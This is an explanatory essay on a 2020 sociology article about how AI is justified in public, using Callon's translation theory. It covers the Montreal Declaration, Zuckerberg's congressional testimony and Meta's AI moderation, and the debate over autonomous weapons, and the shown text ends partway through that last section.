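# "How to translate artificial intelligence?": Roberge, Senneville and Morin on myths and justifications in public talk about AI

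## What does the article argue, and what does it mean by translation?

In *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, the sociologists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin study how people with a stake in artificial intelligence (AI) explain it to the public, and how their explanations help make it seem legitimate. The article appeared in the academic journal *Big Data & Society* in April 2020 and belongs to science and technology studies, a field that examines the social side of how facts and machines are made.

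All three worked at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a research university in Quebec. Roberge was a professor at its Montreal centre. He had held a Canada Research Chair in Digital Culture since 2012, according to Loughborough University's *Professor Jonathan Roberge*. Senneville and Morin belonged to his research group, and Senneville was finishing a master's thesis under his supervision.

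Roberge, Senneville and Morin examine three cases: the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles from 2018; Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress that same year; and the debate over "killer robots", weapons that can attack with little or no human control. Only the first comes from Quebec. The authors link them with a theory about how explanations of a technology gain force.

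### Callon's scallops

Roberge and colleagues use "translate" in a technical sense, which they take from the French sociologist Michel Callon. In Callon's sense, some people define a problem, draw others into their way of solving it, and end up speaking for them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), by contrast, offers translation in the ordinary sense, from jargon into plain words. It contains a "translation manual" for researchers who brief journalists or policymakers, which suggests, for instance, that "intelligence" in machine learning usually means performance on specific benchmarks or tasks.

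Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, developed the idea from a study of scallop fishing in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. By the 1970s the scallops at nearby Brest had almost disappeared and the St Brieuc stock was shrinking too. Three researchers had returned from Japan with a possible remedy. They had seen scallop larvae there attach to collectors in the sea, grow sheltered from predators, and then go back to the seabed for two or three years until harvest.

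Callon calls the first step, defining the problem, problematisation. In their reports, the researchers turned the decline of a fishery into one unanswered question, whether the larvae of the local species, *Pecten maximus*, anchor themselves as the Japanese ones do. They also described everyone else as needing the answer. The fishermen wanted a long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge about a neglected species, and the scallops "wanted" to survive. This made the research programme what Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

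The researchers then had to attract allies, which Callon calls interessement. He takes the word literally, so to interest someone is to put yourself between them and whoever else has a claim on them. For the larvae, the researchers used lines of fine-netted bags, which kept out starfish and protected the larvae from currents and the fishermen's dredges. They used meetings and graphs of the falling stock to interest the fishermen's representatives, and conferences and papers to interest other scientists.

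None of this guarantees enrolment, the step at which the others accept the roles assigned to them. The larvae gave the most trouble. They anchored better where the tides were weakest, came loose when anything disturbed the lines, and developed slowly on supports of straw or broom. Fellow scientists agreed that the larvae anchored, on condition that the researchers credit earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's delegates agreed without discussion.

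The last step is mobilisation, in which a few individuals come to stand for a multitude. About a hundred larvae had anchored in the nets, and the researchers had dealt with a few delegates and colleagues. Yet in November 1974, in a lecture theatre in Brest, three people could say what the scallops of the bay did and what its fishermen wanted. Callon compares counting the anchored larvae to counting votes, and adds: "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

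In the following years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went into the protected area and took the scallops that had grown from the first larvae, despite their delegates' promises. Other scientists, the researchers' laboratory director and their funders became sceptical.

Callon uses the same vocabulary for people and shellfish throughout, so the scallops "negotiate" and later turn "dissident". He calls this rule generalised symmetry. A reader can see the point of it without believing that scallops have intentions, because the plan depended on the larvae as much as on the fishermen, and no argument made in Brest could make the larvae anchor.

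### The same steps in AI

The rise of deep learning, machine learning with many-layered neural networks, is a convenient AI example. The history below comes from Senneville's thesis, Senneville-Robert (2021), *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*. The sorting into Callon's steps is only a fairly loose illustration.

By the late 2000s, companies and scientists held far more data than they could make sense of. Champions of deep learning defined this as the problem and presented their technique as the key to it. They attracted allies in 2012, when a University of Toronto team under Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition competition, with a network almost eleven per cent more accurate than any rival. Enrolment followed quickly. Google took on Hinton's team and later spent nearly US$500 million on DeepMind, a British start-up.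 Facebook opened a network of research laboratories, and Uber hired about forty researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. Some twenty-five governments and supranational bodies accepted the role of backer and drew up AI strategies.

In mobilisation, a handful of scientists came to speak for the whole field. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Roberge (2024), in *If (world2vec) Then vec2politics*, study the Montreal deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio as one such *porte-parole*, or spokesperson, because he is central to Canadian AI, close to politicians and present in the media.

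Unlike the larvae, which stopped anchoring, the networks kept working when people tried them on new tasks. People promoting deep learning could therefore point to real results, and Senneville-Robert lists uses from genetic engineering to marketing.

### From hopes and fears to "cybernetic" AI

Roberge and colleagues write in their abstract that automated technologies rely on how "smart" people expect them to be. What the algorithms do, including their biases and the missteps in their development, shapes a culture around them, and that culture shapes what the technologies become. The ImageNet story fits this well enough, because a contest result raised expectations and the money that came with them paid for more networks.

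The article also claims that excitement and apprehension stay latent until people express them in specific words. General unease about face recognition puts no pressure on anyone until someone turns it into a demand, such as for a ban or an audit. Whoever supplies the words also partly decides what the unease is about. Callon's researchers did roughly this when they turned a worry about dwindling catches into a question about larvae.

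The authors call translations "highly performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. They say that, as a result, justifications turn into legitimate claims, which means that others come to accept an argument that began as one party's defence. Translators turn into "discursive entrepreneurs". The abstract doesn't define this phrase, but it seems to mean people who build a position for themselves by developing a way of talking. The authors also say that power relations turn into new forms of governance and governmentality.

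Governmentality is Michel Foucault's term for governing people through knowledge, incentives and self-regulation more than through commands. Roberge, Morin and Senneville explain their use of it in *Deep Learning's Governmentality*, a book chapter they wrote in 2019. They take from Foucault the ideas that power and knowledge are inseparable, that both move through networks, and that authority works through technologies. They are suspicious of the friendlier word "governance", which people readily hear as "good governance". The word implies that everyone is a partner and that power helps resources circulate but never restricts them. On this view, a government that backs an ethics charter and passes no law is still governing.

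The abstract ends with the role of criticism, which is probably the most distinctive part of the argument. Roberge, Senneville and Morin write that people construct their translations "in face of and in relation to" criticism, and that this reveals the "highly cybernetic" deployment of AI. Cybernetics is the study of systems that work by feedback, such as a thermostat that switches the heating on when the temperature drops. Applied to AI, the idea is that promoters take in complaints as feedback, adjust what they say or do, and continue.

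A footnote in the chapter gives a good small example. IBM announced that it would release a large library of face images for training facial recognition, hoping that better accuracy would curb bias. The American Civil Liberties Union and similar groups held that even better facial recognition was still bad for minorities who face discrimination. IBM's answer addressed the complaint about accuracy but not the groups' objection. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues later take the idea further, describing feedback loops as a norm in AI circles as well as a way of working, and calling for a sociological theory of cybernetics.

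### Justification and myth

Callon is the only theorist the authors name in the abstract, and they define neither "justification" nor "myth" there. The standard sociological account of justification is Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot's. It suits the argument about criticism, but the authors don't commit to it in the abstract.

In *On Justification*, Boltanski and Thévenot sort the reasons people give in public into six "orders of worth", each modeled on the work of a political philosopher. An order of worth is a way of ranking people and things by the good they serve. The civic order, after Rousseau, ranks them by how well they serve the collective interest. The market order, after Adam Smith, ranks them by price and by what buyers desire. The industrial order, after Saint-Simon, ranks them by efficiency, and the people who matter are experts with measurements.

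In *The Sociology of Critical Capacity*, Boltanski and Thévenot (1999) argue that people in a dispute face an "imperative of justification". Both the critic and the person criticized must give reasons of an acceptable kind, which excludes "I don't like your face", for example. A reason is legitimate if the speaker could stand by it in front of anyone. This helps explain what the abstract means by justifications becoming legitimate claims.

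Boltanski and Thévenot also separate two kinds of criticism, using a school examination as their example. One critic says that a pupil's elegant jacket swayed the examiner, which a fairer examination would remedy. Another says, while the police are beating students outside the window, that no examination should be taking place at all. The IBM case divides in the same way. A complaint about error rates is industrial, and can be met with more data. The civil liberties groups raised a civic question about what the tool would do to people who already face discrimination, and accuracy is the wrong test for that. If AI does feed on criticism, it should absorb complaints about error rates much more easily than civic ones.

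It is harder to tell what the article means by "myth", because the word appears in its title but not in its abstract. In everyday use, a myth is a false belief that someone ought to correct. De Saint Laurent uses the word this way in *In Defence of Machine Learning*, where she sets out to debunk what she regards as misconceptions about what AI can do. Sociologists more often mean a widely repeated story about what a technology is and will do, which gives the technology meaning whether or not the story is true. The second sense is more likely here, given how Roberge, Senneville and Morin treat the idea of a hidden truth.

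Their chapter disputes the popular image of AI as a "black box", a device whose workings nobody outside can see. Following the media scholar Taina Bucher, they propose to look at "the boxing of the box", meaning the funding, institutions, data and publicity around the algorithms. They accept that Montreal's AI initiatives shape public perception, but they refuse to equate this with an ideology that hides "any sort of naked truth". The critic's job, they say, is to "question how the box is made, not to put it on fire". They think talk about AI is part of how AI gets made, so treating it only as a deception to expose would leave most of the critic's work undone. Boltanski and Thévenot similarly complain that when sociology explains everything by deception, it can no longer account for how people themselves experience social life.

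Roberge, Senneville and Morin don't quite keep to this. In the same chapter they put the Montreal Declaration among "virtue signaling efforts", and in the abstract they describe stakeholders who set the terms of debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". These judgments may be correct, but under Callon's principle of agnosticism, the observer should not judge the actors' own accounts. A declaration can have real effects and still bind its signatories to very little, but evidence of how little it binds them has to come from what they did afterwards, not from an analysis of their language.

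### Could anything count against the theory?

A theory in which criticism always strengthens its target gives no reason to expect one outcome over another, because it fits them all. Under such a theory, if critics attack an AI project and its promoters make concessions, they have absorbed the criticism. If they concede nothing, the attack has given them a chance to restate their case. If they scale the project back, the system has adapted.

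The best reply to this objection is that translation can fail. Callon says so outright, and in his scallop study it did fail, in ways that anyone could observe: the collectors were empty, the reserve was raided, and funders had doubts. So the framework has room for a criticism or a refusal that does damage. The objection also overstates the claim in the abstract. Roberge, Senneville and Morin say that people build justifications in relation to criticism, not that criticism always helps the criticised. Researchers can check this claim case by case by comparing what promoters said before and after an attack.

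This answers only part of the objection. When the St Brieuc plan failed, the researchers modified their collectors and began a campaign to educate the fishermen, and Callon remarks that translation continues with a different equilibrium. Any defeat can be described this way, as one more round of feedback. Callon also concedes that his account in terms of translation is no more and no less valid than any other. He is offering a vocabulary, which observations can't refute, although they can refute a specific statement made in it if the statement is definite enough.

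The claim that "AI deployment is cybernetic" is not yet definite enough. Blottiere (2023), in another INRS thesis that uses the sociology of translation, reports that controversies over AI's failures contributed to a readjustment among the people and organisations developing it. The cybernetic reading predicts this, but so would anyone who thinks people sometimes learn from their mistakes. The claim would be sharper if it specified in advance what would count against it, such as promoters regularly leaving their justifications unchanged after serious criticism, or critics regularly getting their own test adopted and the project stopped. Because the authors chose the three cases themselves, the cases can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

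## How did the Montreal Declaration shape Quebec's debate on ethical AI?

The Montreal Declaration grew out of a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which a group of researchers held in November 2017. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and DeepMind had recently set up laboratories in Montreal. Most of the organisers came from the Université de Montréal. Senneville-Robert's list of organisers includes the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac; Yoshua Bengio; Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval; and Joëlle Pineau, who already ran Facebook's Montreal laboratory.

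In 2018 the organisers took a draft to the public. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), in *Démarche et méthodologie*, count about fifteen workshops and more than 500 participants, including citizens, experts and people with a stake in AI. They say in one place that the exercise lasted three months and in another that it ran from February to October. Participants read some material at home, heard a briefing, and then discussed scenarios about the near future. One dealt with self-driving cars and how to share the street fairly, and another with restructuring at work. Participants first named ethical problems that might exist in 2025 and then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020.

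The organisers' draft listed seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. In December 2018 they published the final text, with ten principles. The consultation changed the draft mostly by adding to it. Five of the values became principles under more or less the same names. Justice became two principles, equity and diversity, because participants had raised both economic inequality and discrimination. Prudence and environmental sustainability also came out of the workshops. Solidarity was new as well, and knowledge did not become a separate principle.

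### What does a signatory have to do?

*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, from Université de Montréal, includes a principle of prudence, which requires anyone who works on AI to try to foresee the harm it could do and take "appropriate measures" to avoid it. Its principle of democratic participation says AI systems "must be subjected to democratic scrutiny, debate, and control".

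Roberge, Senneville and Morin use the Declaration as one example of what they call "avoiding substantive commitment". On their reading, the drafters define in advance the problems they then offer to solve, which leaves only limited roles for others who might govern AI. They think the drafters acknowledge dangers mainly to show awareness of them. They also object that the drafters never ask whether some technologies should exist, or whether some kinds of surveillance should be illegal.

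Signing the Montreal Declaration commits signatories to little, because its principles come with no duty to report, no audit and no penalty. Visitors to Université de Montréal's sign-up page, *I sign the Declaration*, can sign as citizens or for an organisation. The university's list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, includes Quebec's privacy regulator, the National Research Council of Canada, a large Montreal hospital and the Munich embassy of the Republic of Užupis, a micronation that artists in Vilnius declared.

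Each signatory also decides for itself what the principles require, including how to weigh them against one another, since the drafters didn't rank them. Dilhac has explained the lack of ranking with a medical example, arguing that privacy may matter less than usual in medicine if using the data improves patients' health and the patients consent. That is sensible enough, but nobody checks how a company that has signed weighs the principles.

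The charge of "avoiding substantive commitment" fits the Declaration's enforcement better than its content. Its ten principles include some sixty sub-principles, a few quite definite. One is that the code of algorithms public authorities use to make decisions must be accessible to all, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. A public agency that signed the Declaration and kept such code secret would clearly be breaking its word, though it would face no penalty. Other sub-principles are so broad that, as Roberge and colleagues complain, they aren't specifically about AI. For instance, AI systems must help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions.

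The workshops provide better support for the phrase. Dilhac and Abrassart report that every discussion table, whatever its sector, agreed on three priorities: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. The organisers didn't hide the demand for law. A university can't pass laws, but they wrote 35 policy recommendations alongside the Declaration's principles. Even so, a company could sign the principles without supporting any law, the first thing participants had asked for.

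### How the consultation produced legitimacy

Senneville developed the critique further in his 2021 thesis, which is based on twelve interviews in Montreal and Toronto and a press review. He argues that the consultation moved democratic legitimacy from the public to the people who ran it.

The AI researchers behind the Declaration start with technical credibility, as Bengio's reputation in deep learning is enough to get an ethics project noticed and moving. The workshops then give citizens' views on AI ethics an organised form for the first time. Some 500 people come to represent the population of Quebec, but because their view took shape inside the consultation, it counts as the public's view only in the form the organisers gave it. The Declaration now combines expert credibility with a popular mandate. This makes the researchers credible on social questions in which they had no training,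 and they can use it in debates about how society should use AI, in the competition between research centres, and in negotiations over new institutions that mix university and industry.

Senneville calls the Declaration an "arme de légitimation massive", a weapon of mass legitimation. In Callon's terms, it is a device for enrolment, and enrolment lasts only until the people represented reject their spokespersons.

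One AI professor interviewed for the study belonged neither to Mila, the institute built around Bengio's research, nor to any of the private laboratories in the study. He attended one Declaration workshop and thought that it "came from a good feeling" but was badly designed. He said the material was close to science fiction and that poorly informed participants were chatting as if in a bar. He would rather have discussed data brokers, who were already selling people's personal data. He also thought the questions were leading, since anyone asked whether robots should kill people will say no. He called the exercise "a demagogic validation of something that was already in place".

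This is one informant describing one workshop out of about fifteen, and the organisers' documents contradict him in places. When he asked why they were discussing events fifty years away, someone told him that acting properly today meant thinking about risks that far ahead. But the scenarios in the organisers' report are set in 2025, only seven years ahead. The claim that everything was already in place also goes too far, because participants' concerns led to new principles. He may still be right about the workshop he saw, and his more general point, that whoever writes the scenarios decides much of what people will talk about, doesn't depend on his memory of it. For example, people in a workshop on sharing the street with self-driving cars are unlikely to bring up data brokers.

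The rest of the argument fits Bengio better than Dilhac, who works on ethics and political theory and didn't need a workshop to speak about them. The interviews provide the least evidence for the last step, in which the researchers use their new legitimacy, but there is some in the public record. In May 2019 Dilhac told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that more than 500 people had taken part in person, and that only a participatory process could sustain the public's trust, according to the transcript (*Témoignages*, 2019). He was using the consultation much as Senneville's argument predicts. The transcript doesn't show whether the members gave his views more weight because of it.

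The creation of an observatory is probably the strongest evidence of the Declaration's influence. In May 2018, while the consultation was still under way, a committee commissioned by the Quebec government published a strategy for the AI sector. It recommended making Quebec a centre of expertise in responsible AI, partly to help the region compete, and setting up an observatory. A few days after the Declaration came out, Quebec's public research funder chose a consortium led by Langlois to run the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology. The observatory started with more than 150 researchers, over half of them social scientists, and more than C$2 million a year for at least five years. Its tasks were research, monitoring, public deliberation and advice to policymakers.

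One of the Declaration's organisers was soon running a well-funded body with a mandate to organise further consultations. But the committee had recommended the observatory before the organisers finished collecting the public's views, so the government's interest in ethical AI can't have come only from the legitimacy that the finished Declaration provided.

Senneville-Robert says it is hard to know what motivated people such as Bengio and Dilhac. He thinks it most prudent to assume that they sincerely wanted AI to be more ethical, and that their work also raised Montreal's international profile.

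### Critics and the promise of law

Senneville quotes Joëlle Gélinas, a researcher at the Institut de recherche et d'informations socio-économiques (IRIS), a Quebec research institute, who said that the Declaration offered grand principles but no specific constraints, and nothing about the laws or standards that companies would have to obey. She said it was more in "observation" mode than regulation. In a 2019 report, she and two colleagues argued that Montreal's reputation for ethics gave local companies a kind of seal that would help them sell abroad. The seal did nothing to ensure that the citizens whose taxes had helped pay for the industry would share in the gains.

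A law could address the first complaint, but the second would remain even if every company fully followed all ten principles, because none of them deals with who profits from publicly funded research. The closest is equity, which requires AI to contribute to "a just and equitable society", and a company can agree to that without giving the public anything in return.

In 2024 a legal scholar criticized several assumptions in the Declaration, starting with its sharp line between artificial and natural intelligence. The drafters open the preamble by saying that autonomous systems can now do what "natural intelligence alone" could do before, such as processing large quantities of information. But no person ever processed such quantities alone. When a government office decides on a visa or a benefit, the outcome depends on officials, forms, databases and institutional habits as well as on software.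 A principle that treats person and machine as separate will not cover most of the ways such a decision can go wrong.

The second assumption was that harm lies in the future. In the preamble, AI systems "can" restrict people's choices and "can" worsen inequality, although by 2018 researchers had already documented discrimination by algorithms in use. The critic linked this to the makeup of the drafting team, which had no experts from race studies, disability studies or science and technology studies. She proposed that future drafters seek out people who disagree with them. The AI professor in Senneville's thesis had made a similar complaint about the workshop scenarios, so the objection has some support from inside the process.

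This criticism is a bit hard on the preamble, where the drafters also call ruling society through algorithmic procedures "an old pipe dream." They weren't naive about technology, but they said less about specific systems already in use in Quebec.

The organisers heard many of these objections early, and their response is good evidence for what Roberge and colleagues say about criticism. In their 2018 report, Dilhac and Abrassart write that people had asked them whether this was a rather vain exercise by academics, whether writing ethical rules for AI amounted to endorsing it, and why they didn't spend the energy on criticising AI instead. They answer that none of these is a bad question and that past technologies have given people grounds for distrust, but they ask the critics to join the deliberation and not undermine it. They write that criticism alone will neither stop technological innovation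 nor change its course.

That is close to the "cybernetic" pattern that Roberge and colleagues describe. The critic's doubt becomes a reason to attend the next workshop. The possibility that Quebec might decide not to build or buy some kinds of AI drops out of the discussion. But taking part did produce new principles and a unanimous request for legislation.

Dilhac gave the fullest defence in his testimony to the Commons committee. He argued that society must first settle its ethical principles and then develop standards, regulations and laws from them. He conceded that the Declaration "is not binding" and compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, which isn't binding either. He also said that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" and must leave legislation to parliaments. This is a little at odds with Pineau's role as an organiser, since she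 directed a Facebook laboratory, although she was also a professor at McGill University.

The comparison with Helsinki suggests a test. Helsinki matters in practice because ethics committees and medical journals made it a condition of doing and publishing research. If Dilhac is right, someone with power over AI developers should similarly start to insist on the Montreal principles, whereas more signatures with little other change would support the critics.

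Another witness at the same hearing, Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, gave a reason to worry about the second outcome. He thought transparency rules could do harm by creating "the impression that something has happened" when nobody was monitoring the results. A declaration without monitoring carries the same risk. Sandvig preferred audits modeled on housing discrimination tests, in which two testers approach the same landlord and compare the answers. Outsiders can run such tests on an AI system even if the company hasn't signed a declaration and won't cooperate.

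### What followed by 2026

The number of signatures grew. Inven_T (2021), a Université de Montréal group that works on responsible innovation, counted 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations in November 2021. By May 2026 the university listed 306 organisations, including Mila. The professor in Senneville's thesis said he knew of companies that had refused to sign because their lawyers saw nothing in the text that a company could legally commit to. If this second-hand account is true, some lawyers took the Declaration more seriously as a commitment than its critics did.

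Applying the principles was slower. In June 2024, one talk at an industry day supported by Quebec's public research funder was still about how to put the Declaration into practice, according to the participants' joint summary, *Action IA* (2024).

Quebec now has a binding rule that resembles part of the Declaration. Since September 2023, a privacy reform known as Law 25 has required companies and public bodies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and, on request, to explain the main factors and parameters behind it. The Declaration's sub-principle on justifying decisions is very similar and also uses the words "factors and parameters". The similarity doesn't prove that legislators took the idea from the Declaration, because European data protection law already gave people rights to information about automated decisions. The rule fits Dilhac's sequence of principles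 first and law later. It also answers part of the IRIS complaint, since it applies to companies whether or not they have signed the Declaration.

Since 2019 a federal directive has required departments to assess the impact of their own automated decision systems, but it doesn't cover private companies. In 2022 the government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have put legal duties on companies behind "high-impact" systems. In *New Report*, McKelvey (2024) announced a study, co-edited by Roberge, that questioned the assumptions behind the bill. It found that Canadian AI policy was mostly economic and industrial policy, with no clear mandates for consulting the public. AIDA died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

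The government consulted the public again in October 2025, in a 30-day online exercise that drew more than 11,300 participants, over twenty times as many as the Montreal workshops. The Government of Canada's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026) presents the exercise as a sign of Canada's commitment to democratic participation. Civil society groups objected that the deadline was too short, that the questionnaire favoured commercial interests, and that the task force advising the government included no human rights advocates. Senneville had made much the same argument about Montreal, that organisers can claim a mandate from answers that their own questions shaped.

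A national AI strategy followed in June 2026. Lawyers writing for Droit-inc, a Quebec legal news site, titled their analysis of it *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (2026), or "a structure without a regulatory framework". The government introduced more legislation on issues related to AI than on AI itself. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that it also introduced a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media. The privacy bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). By July the government was also planning a powerful regulator for online safety and privacy, which some experts welcomed and others found worrying, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital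 regulator would work* (2026). If created, the regulator will be able to hold companies to at least one of the ten Montreal principles, privacy.

Governments and companies still sign declarations about AI. In November 2026 Canada joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), in which governments affirm a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also joined.

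Quebec's politicians have taken up the same form. IVADO (2026), a Montreal AI consortium with a staff member among the Declaration's organisers, announced in August that four major provincial parties had endorsed a code of conduct for using AI in politics. Less than two weeks later, with an election approaching, Hébert-Bernier (2026) reported in *Élections* that the main parties disagreed about AI's place in Quebec's society and government, so they apparently found it easier to agree on rules for their own use of AI than on AI policy.

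## How were Facebook's content moderation and autonomous weapons justified in public?

In their abstract, Roberge and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg presented machine learning to Congress as "the solution to the many problems the platform might encounter". They say the weapons case concerns "normative renegotiations" around the gradual introduction of "killer robots". The abstract doesn't name any senator, state or campaign, so readers can check these descriptions against the public record but can't tell from it which evidence Roberge and colleagues used.

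### Why Congress called Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg testified to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018, and the U.S. Senate published the transcript as *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019). The next day he testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (*Facebook*, 2018).

The immediate cause was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 300,000 people had used a quiz app on Facebook that also collected their friends' data, which gave the firm information on some 87 million users. Facebook learned of this in 2015, asked the firm to delete the data and accepted the firm's word that it had. Facebook did not tell the users or the Federal Trade Commission. Senators also wanted to know about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had run about 470 fake accounts and pages on Facebook.

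The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in roughly five hours of Zuckerberg's Senate testimony. But his remedies for the Cambridge Analytica affair were to audit the firm, investigate other apps and tighten limits on the data developers could access. AI came up when senators asked about what people post and who posts it.

### Hate speech, elections and Myanmar

Senator John Thune asked Zuckerberg how Facebook distinguishes hate speech from legitimate political discourse, and for examples of where it draws the line. Zuckerberg began by recalling his college dorm room in 2004, when Facebook had no AI and had to wait for users to complain. He then cited the removal of terrorist propaganda as a success, saying that of the ISIS and al-Qaida content Facebook took down, its AI systems flagged 99 per cent before any human saw it. He said hate speech was harder because it depends on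 nuances of language, but he was optimistic that AI tools would handle some of those nuances "over a 5- to 10-year period".

When Senator Thune asked about the line between harsh politics and hate, Zuckerberg gave no example of speech on either side. He talked about how accurately software could find violations, which engineers can improve. But before software can look for violations, someone has to judge what people may say to one another. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, Zuckerberg gave an industrial answer to a civic question. Each senator had only five minutes, so haste may explain some of this.

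The 99 per cent figure is also easy to misread. If people upload 1,000 propaganda posts and Facebook removes 100, of which its AI flagged 99 first, the figure is 99 per cent even though 900 posts are still up. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* reported it as 99 per cent of all such propaganda. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group that tracks extremists online, disputed Zuckerberg's claims the same day in *CEP On Facebook Senate Hearing* and said it still regularly found extremist content on Facebook, which can be true even if the 99 per cent figure is correct.

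Senator Dianne Feinstein asked what Facebook was doing to keep foreign actors out of American elections. Zuckerberg said that new AI tools were better at identifying fake accounts. Facebook had removed tens of thousands of them around the French and German elections and a special Senate election in Alabama, before they could do significant harm. He called the contest with Russian operators "an arms race". That's a fair description of security work, but it also makes any later failure a reason to invest more in the same tools. He also promised that more than 20,000 people would be working on security and content review by the end of the year.

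Senator Patrick Leahy raised Myanmar, where UN investigators had blamed Facebook for a role in inciting possible genocide against the Rohingya. He described a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist, which Facebook's detection system had missed. It was removed only after repeated attempts and the involvement of civil society groups. Zuckerberg offered work with local groups to identify "hate figures", a team to change the product in such countries, and dozens more reviewers who could read Burmese. He didn't offer AI, so the abstract's description fits the exchanges with Thune and Feinstein much better than this one, which concerned probably the gravest charge of the afternoon.

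### What became of the promises

Zuckerberg told Thune that people would measure Facebook by its results. His forecast for hate speech was for some time between April 2023 and April 2028, and most of that period has now passed.

By Facebook's own measure, progress came early. At the start of 2018 its systems found 38 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, and by the end of 2020 they found about 97 per cent. Like the figure for terrorism, this one leaves out whatever Facebook missed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents in which staff estimated that the posts the company removed accounted for only 3 to 5 per cent of the views of hate speech. Facebook replied that it also showed such posts to fewer people, and that hate speech had fallen to about five in every 10,000 views.

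In January 2025 Meta, as Zuckerberg's company now called itself, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and allowed more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations and went back to waiting for users to report them, the method Zuckerberg had told Thune Facebook used in its dorm-room days. Zuckerberg said the filters removed too much legitimate speech. The change also showed that Meta could move the line Thune had asked about, whether or not its AI improved.

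Automated enforcement continued for the most serious content, with some impressive results. In March, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems which, in early tests, stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas earlier tools covered about 80 languages. None of the test results Meta listed was about hate speech.

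Meta also said it would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests once sent to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The change could save the company billions of dollars a year. Meta wanted AI to do more than 90 per cent of the reviewing for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), also based on that report.

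In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was a "mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations.

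Judged by Meta's average, Zuckerberg's forecast was about right, though a little early. But the employees could also be right, because a system can beat human reviewers overall and still do badly in a language with few users, as with Burmese in 2018.

Human review also does serious harm, since it exposes people to the worst material on the internet all day. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, thinks Meta can't win either way, but adds that it made the decisions that let its platforms grow to this size. Zuckerberg's case for AI in 2018 took that size for granted. A better classifier would not have addressed the concerns of a senator who thought Facebook was too big to police.

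### What people are renegotiating about weapons

The Red Cross and the US military both define an autonomous weapon roughly as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank and dives at what it finds qualifies, unlike one whose pilot picks each target over a video link. Some existing weapons meet the definition or come close. For example, warships have for decades carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and few people object to them.

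This helps explain the phrase "normative renegotiations", where a norm is a shared view of what is acceptable in war. Weapons gain autonomy one function at a time, so there is no obvious moment when a government must accept or reject killer robots. People revise the norm gradually, often by arguing about whether it covers particular weapons already in use.

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons can be more precise than people and keep soldiers out of danger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine without fear or anger might follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. Supporters also make the practical argument that a drone able to finish an attack alone still works after the enemy jams its radio link.

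One objection is about accountability. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, its commander may not have foreseen the error and its programmers didn't choose the target. The machine can't be held accountable either, a point made in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The other objection is that killing people because software matched them to a profile violates their dignity, however accurate the match. Stop Killer Robots, in its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, calls this kind of treatment "digital dehumanisation".

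The precision argument is a prediction that tests could disprove, and it would also have to hold in real fighting, against enemies who try to fool the sensors. A law could partly solve the accountability problem by making whoever launches the weapon liable for what it does, though that may mean punishing people for things they couldn't predict. Greater precision doesn't answer the dignity objection, though it's not obvious that firing an artillery shell at a map reference treats the victims with any more dignity than using an autonomous weapon would. The benefit to soldiers is real, but a government that risks fewer of its own troops may also go to war more readily.

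### "Meaningful human control"

In November 2017, the month of the forum that led to the Montreal Declaration, Canadian AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton sent an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. They asked Canada to support an international ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that weapons cross a moral line when they remove "meaningful human control" over choosing targets and using lethal force.

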